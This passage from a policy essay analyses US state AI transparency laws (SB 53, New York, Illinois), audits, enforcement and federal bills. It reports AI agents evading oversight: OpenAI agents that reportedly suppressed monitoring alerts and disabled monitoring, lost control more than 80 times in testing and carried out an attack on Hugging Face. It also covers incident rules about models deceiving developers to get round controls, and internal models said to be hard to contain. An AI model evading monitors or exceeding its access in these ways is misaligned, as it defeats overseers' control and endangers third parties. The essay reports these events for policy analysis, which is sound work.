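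Delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose that models' ability on some measure doubles every six months. Evidence from seven months ago then comes from models with about 45% of the current ability. If AI research speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the figure drops to about 9%. Periodic reports therefore work only if the safeguards are strong enough for the models the company might build before the next report. If progress accelerates, the company has to report more often or make its safeguards stronger to leave a larger margin.

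Periodic reports are also a lot of work to write and read. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages of mostly new material. Periodic reports can reveal a company's plans to competitors too, though a rule could let companies wait a few months before publicly describing an unreleased model if they tell the government about it sooner.

Periodic reports can't entirely replace release reports, because customers need some information on the day a model comes out. A sensible division would be a short report at launch, with the basic facts and the latest test results, and a longer one every three months on all the company's models, including internal ones.

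### What the state learns about internal models

SB 53 already imposes a periodic duty of this kind. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

This is the act's most direct answer to the problem of internal models, but a company could comply with it and reveal very little. The subsection doesn't require an assessment each quarter. The company must follow the approach to internal risk in its own framework, so it can't easily skip assessments altogether, but it can decide in that framework how often to make them. The subsection also doesn't require the summary to name the models, describe their abilities or explain how the company monitors them, and it doesn't require the company to publish anything.

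A useful summary from Heron's developer would state:

- which unreleased models staff use, and how they compare with the best public one;
- what the models may do without human approval, and which systems they can reach;
- what share of that activity the monitors cover;
- any incidents, and any safeguards that were off;
- how large the company thinks the remaining risk is, and what has changed since the last summary.

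The office could then compare one quarter with the next. It would notice, for example, if the models' access to company systems kept growing while the share of activity being monitored fell.

Reporting in November 2026 made these summaries look more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones.

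The sources were anonymous and the article doesn't give the results of specific tests, so outsiders can't judge how severe the problems are. But the companies have confirmed parts of the article. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2, and OpenAI has acknowledged pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

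If companies kept their best models to themselves, the three states' transparency reports would cover only the weaker ones. A company might earn money from an internal model by running it on customers' problems and selling them the answers. Because the customers would never get access to the model itself, this might not trigger a public report, however powerful the model was.

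## Checking compliance and acting on disclosures

Governments can use a developer's disclosures to inform later rules, hold the developer to its own promises, and punish false statements. They can also have outsiders check the evidence, or decide whether the developer may release a model. California mostly relies on the first three, which give the state the least power. Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028, and several proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a model's release.

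### Informing later rules

Disclosure can help even a regulator that cannot punish anyone. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 largely for this reason. The act lets companies design their own safety practices and gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

Capability tests are the most useful of the four disclosures here. If Heron's developer published only its framework, lawmakers would learn how the company planned to handle a dangerous ability, but not whether any model had it or how fast it was improving.

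Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require safety cases at this stage, without any power to restrict a release. Officials would get practice in reviewing them, and could turn the best safety methods into rules for less advanced models. If the evidence later pointed to serious risk, the government could add enforcement powers. SB 53 will give officials less of this practice, because its transparency reports only have to summarise a company's assessments.

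Incident reports provide evidence about what happens outside tests. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins list four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
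- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This definition leaves out some serious events. If a thief copied Heron's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone died or was injured. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the last item. Even then, a company could dispute whether its agents had deceived it or whether the risk was materially higher.

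The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

The public will learn less about incidents than the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether a particular company filed one. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated.

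### Holding developers to their promises

The framework is the most important document for holding a developer to its commitments, because it contains them. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

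These fines are small for large developers. Even for one that only just counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

The best-documented dispute so far began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

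OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who also criticised Anthropic's legal framework, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

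Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, settling the matter also required establishing what the model could do. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Without the published risk rating, outsiders would have had no reason to think the promise applied.

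If OpenAI's staff had always read the clause this way, the safety report only explained an existing promise. If they adopted this reading when the model was nearly ready, the company had in effect changed its framework, and SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes. An investigator could look for messages or minutes from before the release that show how staff understood the clause.

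A safety case would have made this easier to judge, because OpenAI would have had to write down the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, cite its evidence and explain why the proxy tests were good enough. Buhl and colleagues see this kind of assessment as one of the main uses of safety cases in regulation. A government can tell developers exactly which tests and safeguards to use, or it can require them to keep risk acceptable by methods of their choice and use safety cases to judge whether they have done enough.

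Buhl and colleagues think the second approach suits frontier AI fairly well, partly because developers know more than regulators do and there are few companies to supervise. But reviewing a safety case takes expert judgement, whereas checking compliance with a rule is quick and gives consistent results. The public may also find it hard to tell whether officials were too lenient, and companies get less legal certainty. Buhl and colleagues are unsure which approach is more open to industry influence, since companies can lobby over rules as well as over individual reviews.

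### Punishing false statements

The four disclosures are of little use if developers can lie in them. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

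A statement has to meet both conditions. Suppose Heron's developer announces that its filter catches 95% of harmful requests. If careful tests supported the figure and a new kind of attack later proved it wrong, the exception should apply. If an executive sincerely believed the figure but nobody had tested the filter, the statement was probably made in good faith but wasn't reasonable.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has a narrower ban. It covers only statements in a transparency report, and only those that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. The executive's untested figure might therefore be legal under the bill, and so might a false claim in a blog post.

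Safety test results are especially useful for enforcing these bans because an investigator can compare a reported figure, such as "95%", with the test records, while a vague claim like "our safeguards are strong" is hard to disprove.

Whistleblower protection is important because much of the evidence of a false statement will be inside the company. California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

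The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on Heron's billing system who noticed that the filters were off for some customers might not be protected.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same legal basis, and neither report mentions SB 53.

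The suit therefore doesn't appear to depend on SB 53, although the state could use the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law to bring in breaches of other laws. The two older legal theories also fit Bonta's complaint better than SB 53, which requires a company to publish its safety rules and follow them but doesn't directly prohibit careless testing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

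Part of the suit is still about disclosure. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and says its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

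The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would be $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each customer who had seen a misleading promise as a violation, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each company. The old law could therefore cost OpenAI much less or much more than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

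Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. Besides the figure of 80, the suit cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report on how hard it is to supervise more capable models. Companies' lawyers may conclude that disclosing such findings is risky. This is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, because keeping quiet would then be a legal risk too.

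Compulsory disclosure has not yet given investigators everything they want. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, and the office says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have jointly demanded more transparency about the incident.

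Prosecutors also need people who can understand the answers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Having outsiders verify

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor each year under Illinois law. The auditor has to determine whether the company has substantially complied with the act. No other American law yet requires this. Latham & Watkins set out the main rules:

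- **Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access.** The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.
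- **Contents.** The report describes the methods, any material deviations from the act and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and discloses the auditors' conflicts of interest.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

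The company also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, so the act doesn't automatically give officials more of the report than the public gets. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

Good auditors may be scarce at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may never have run an audit. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings.

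An audit can find full compliance with a poor framework. Suppose Heron's framework requires stronger safeguards only if the model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed in producing a dangerous virus. A trial finds that Heron makes them nine times as likely, and the company releases it without stronger safeguards. The auditor correctly confirms that the trial took place, that the right executive reviewed the result and that the company published an accurate summary, and so finds no violations.

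The audit still has some value, because the public now knows what the company's rules were and that the company followed them. But the company should also explain in a safety case why ten is a sensible threshold, and external reviewers, rather than the auditor, should judge that explanation.

#### Checking whether the protections are adequate

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer would also need a federally licensed, independent verification organisation to assess whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. This verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

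The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This could allow a lot of risk. Suppose Heron would bring $10 billion a year in benefits and had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $500 billion. The expected loss would be $5 billion a year, so Heron would meet the standard, even though a catastrophe would be more likely than not within 70 years. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

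A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to list every problem they can think of, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

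Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this approach to verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. That may be true, but developers could also look for the most lenient verifier. The threat of losing their licence discourages verifiers from being lenient, though perhaps only after an AI model has failed.

Voluntary audits may come sooner. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. President Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. They also aim to have an independent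 committee of each board review compliance by the end of January.

### Permitting or blocking a model

Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways as older industries in which a company can't start work until a regulator accepts its safety case. The safety case is the most important disclosure for this decision because the regulator has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough. If Heron's developer sent only its test scores, officials would have to build the safety argument themselves.

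The three state laws give nobody this power, but the EU has part of it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can run its own tests on a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue ($60 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and it can begin a case with information requests that it doesn't have to publish. Outsiders may therefore not learn for some time how it is using these powers.

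The American government can also stop a model without a licensing law. In June 2026 it put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users. A statute could specify what evidence the government needs for such a decision and how a company can challenge it.

#### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

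| | Who judges safety | Standard | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (July text)** | Licensed private verifiers, for very large developers | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | When the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verifiers, with a federal regulator over them | The conditions for federal approval | Before release, by withholding approval |
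| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Before release, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders to halt almost as soon as the bill passed |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Registered outside evaluators, then a federal judge | No foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed catastrophe | When the judge agrees to a request from the Department of Commerce |

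Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The draft uses the state laws' thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

The proposals would have very different consequences for the version of Heron that makes novices nine times as likely to succeed. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test it before the company's own staff could use it, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval before releasing it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could report that the safeguards were inadequate. The act's power to suspend or restrict development, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are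 lawmakers pushing?* (2026), could be used only if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that the danger was near.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which leaves open how early the government could act. Officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe is imminent if nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier.

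The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three congressional proposals that directly deals with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

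The same proposal would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent. If Heron's developer had listed a defeater and released the model without answering it, the safety case would be strong evidence of negligence. A company might respond by listing fewer defeaters, so whoever judges negligence should also treat an obvious omission as a sign of it.

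### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of SB 53 defend it as a flexible first step and don't claim that it is enough. Singer and colleagues write that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They expect California to need better outside testing, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates its own development. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the disclosures.)

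Critics reply that a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says SB 53 only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If so, the evidence available to a regulator may get worse while it waits for better evidence.

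The critics are right that disclosure alone can't stop a determined company. The strongest reply is that an approval regime needs disclosure too. A licensing office with no experience of safety cases, few expert staff and no reliable tests would have to either approve models it didn't understand or delay them all. But this is a reason to build up the office quickly, and it doesn't justify leaving the office powerless in the meantime. An emergency power to halt a model, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, could start long before a full licensing system was ready.

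Other people worry that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory government tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI probably had business interests as well as real safety concerns, because compulsory reviews would favour well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

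This objection is stronger against licensing than against the state laws, which require a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to publish little more than basic facts about its model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would cover some start-ups that the states' heavier duties don't, because it would count a developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. But a company that can spend $1 billion can probably afford an audit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics had objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

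A government could also abuse the power to block models. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Even so, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use its role in deciding who gets early access to new models to target companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

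Anthropic's draft would guard against this by having a judge decide and barring every federal agency except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model. The company benefits from a rule that makes its models hard to block, but a judge could also protect a smaller competitor from an unfair decision. The main drawback is delay, which a law could reduce by letting the government halt a model for a few days while the court considers the evidence.

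#### One national rule or many state ones

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. So far the differences are modest, and a developer can meet all three states' ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead if the state's emergency management agency designates one. The problem would be much worse if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

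The White House has opposed at least one other state AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required public safety plans from large developers and child protection plans for some popular chatbots. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

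The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the three states' frontier laws with federal ones, Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised version would keep stricter state laws in place, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also adds audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the new bill.

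A national rule would be simpler for companies, but it would end the states' experiments. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it in 2027, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.
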